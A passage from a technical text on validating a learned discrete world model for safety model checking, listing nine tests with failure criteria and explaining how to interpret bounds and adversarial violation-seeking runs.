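| | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every value that one step passes to the next | the finite state leaves out any of them |
| 2 | Freeze the encoder and encode the same frames twice | with a deterministic encoder, any token changes |
| 3 | Encode pairs of situations that differ only in a fact relevant to the property | pairs share a code more often than the error budget allows |
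| 4 | Compare labels with the truth on new episodes | unsafe frames have codes labelled safe, or many codes have no label |
| 5 | Decode predicted codes and encode the results again | the label changes, or sequences with and without this detour drift apart |
| 6 | Measure the one-step error under several policies | $\varepsilon$ exceeds its budget in any group of relevant states |
| 7 | Compare how often each label occurs within $H$ steps in the model and in the environment | the difference exceeds the budget plus the sampling error |
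| 8 | Run the check with intervals and a sink state | the upper limit exceeds the acceptable risk |
| 9 | Try to cause violations in the real environment or its simulator | they occur more often than the upper limit allows |

The order of the tests matters because a fault that an early test would catch can make later results look good. For example, a collapsed model passes test 6 with an error near zero, and only tests 3 and 4 reveal the problem. Retraining the encoder changes what the codes mean, which requires rerunning every test from the second onwards.

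If test 8 fails with both limits above the acceptable risk, the model contains a dangerous policy, and one should run that policy in a simulator to find out whether the danger is real. If only the upper limit is too high, the result is undecided, and more data for the rows with the widest intervals, or more successors per row, may settle it.

Test 9 needs two kinds of policy. The checker's maximizing policy shows whether the dangers in the model exist in reality. It can't reveal dangers missing from the model, so the test also needs a policy trained in the simulator itself to cause violations. Suppose this second policy causes a collision in 15% of 1,060 episodes of 15 steps. The true rate is then at least 10% with more than 99% confidence, well above the upper limit of 7% in the example. A label, the choice of state or the estimate of $\varepsilon$ must be wrong, and the recorded collisions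 are the first place to look for the error.
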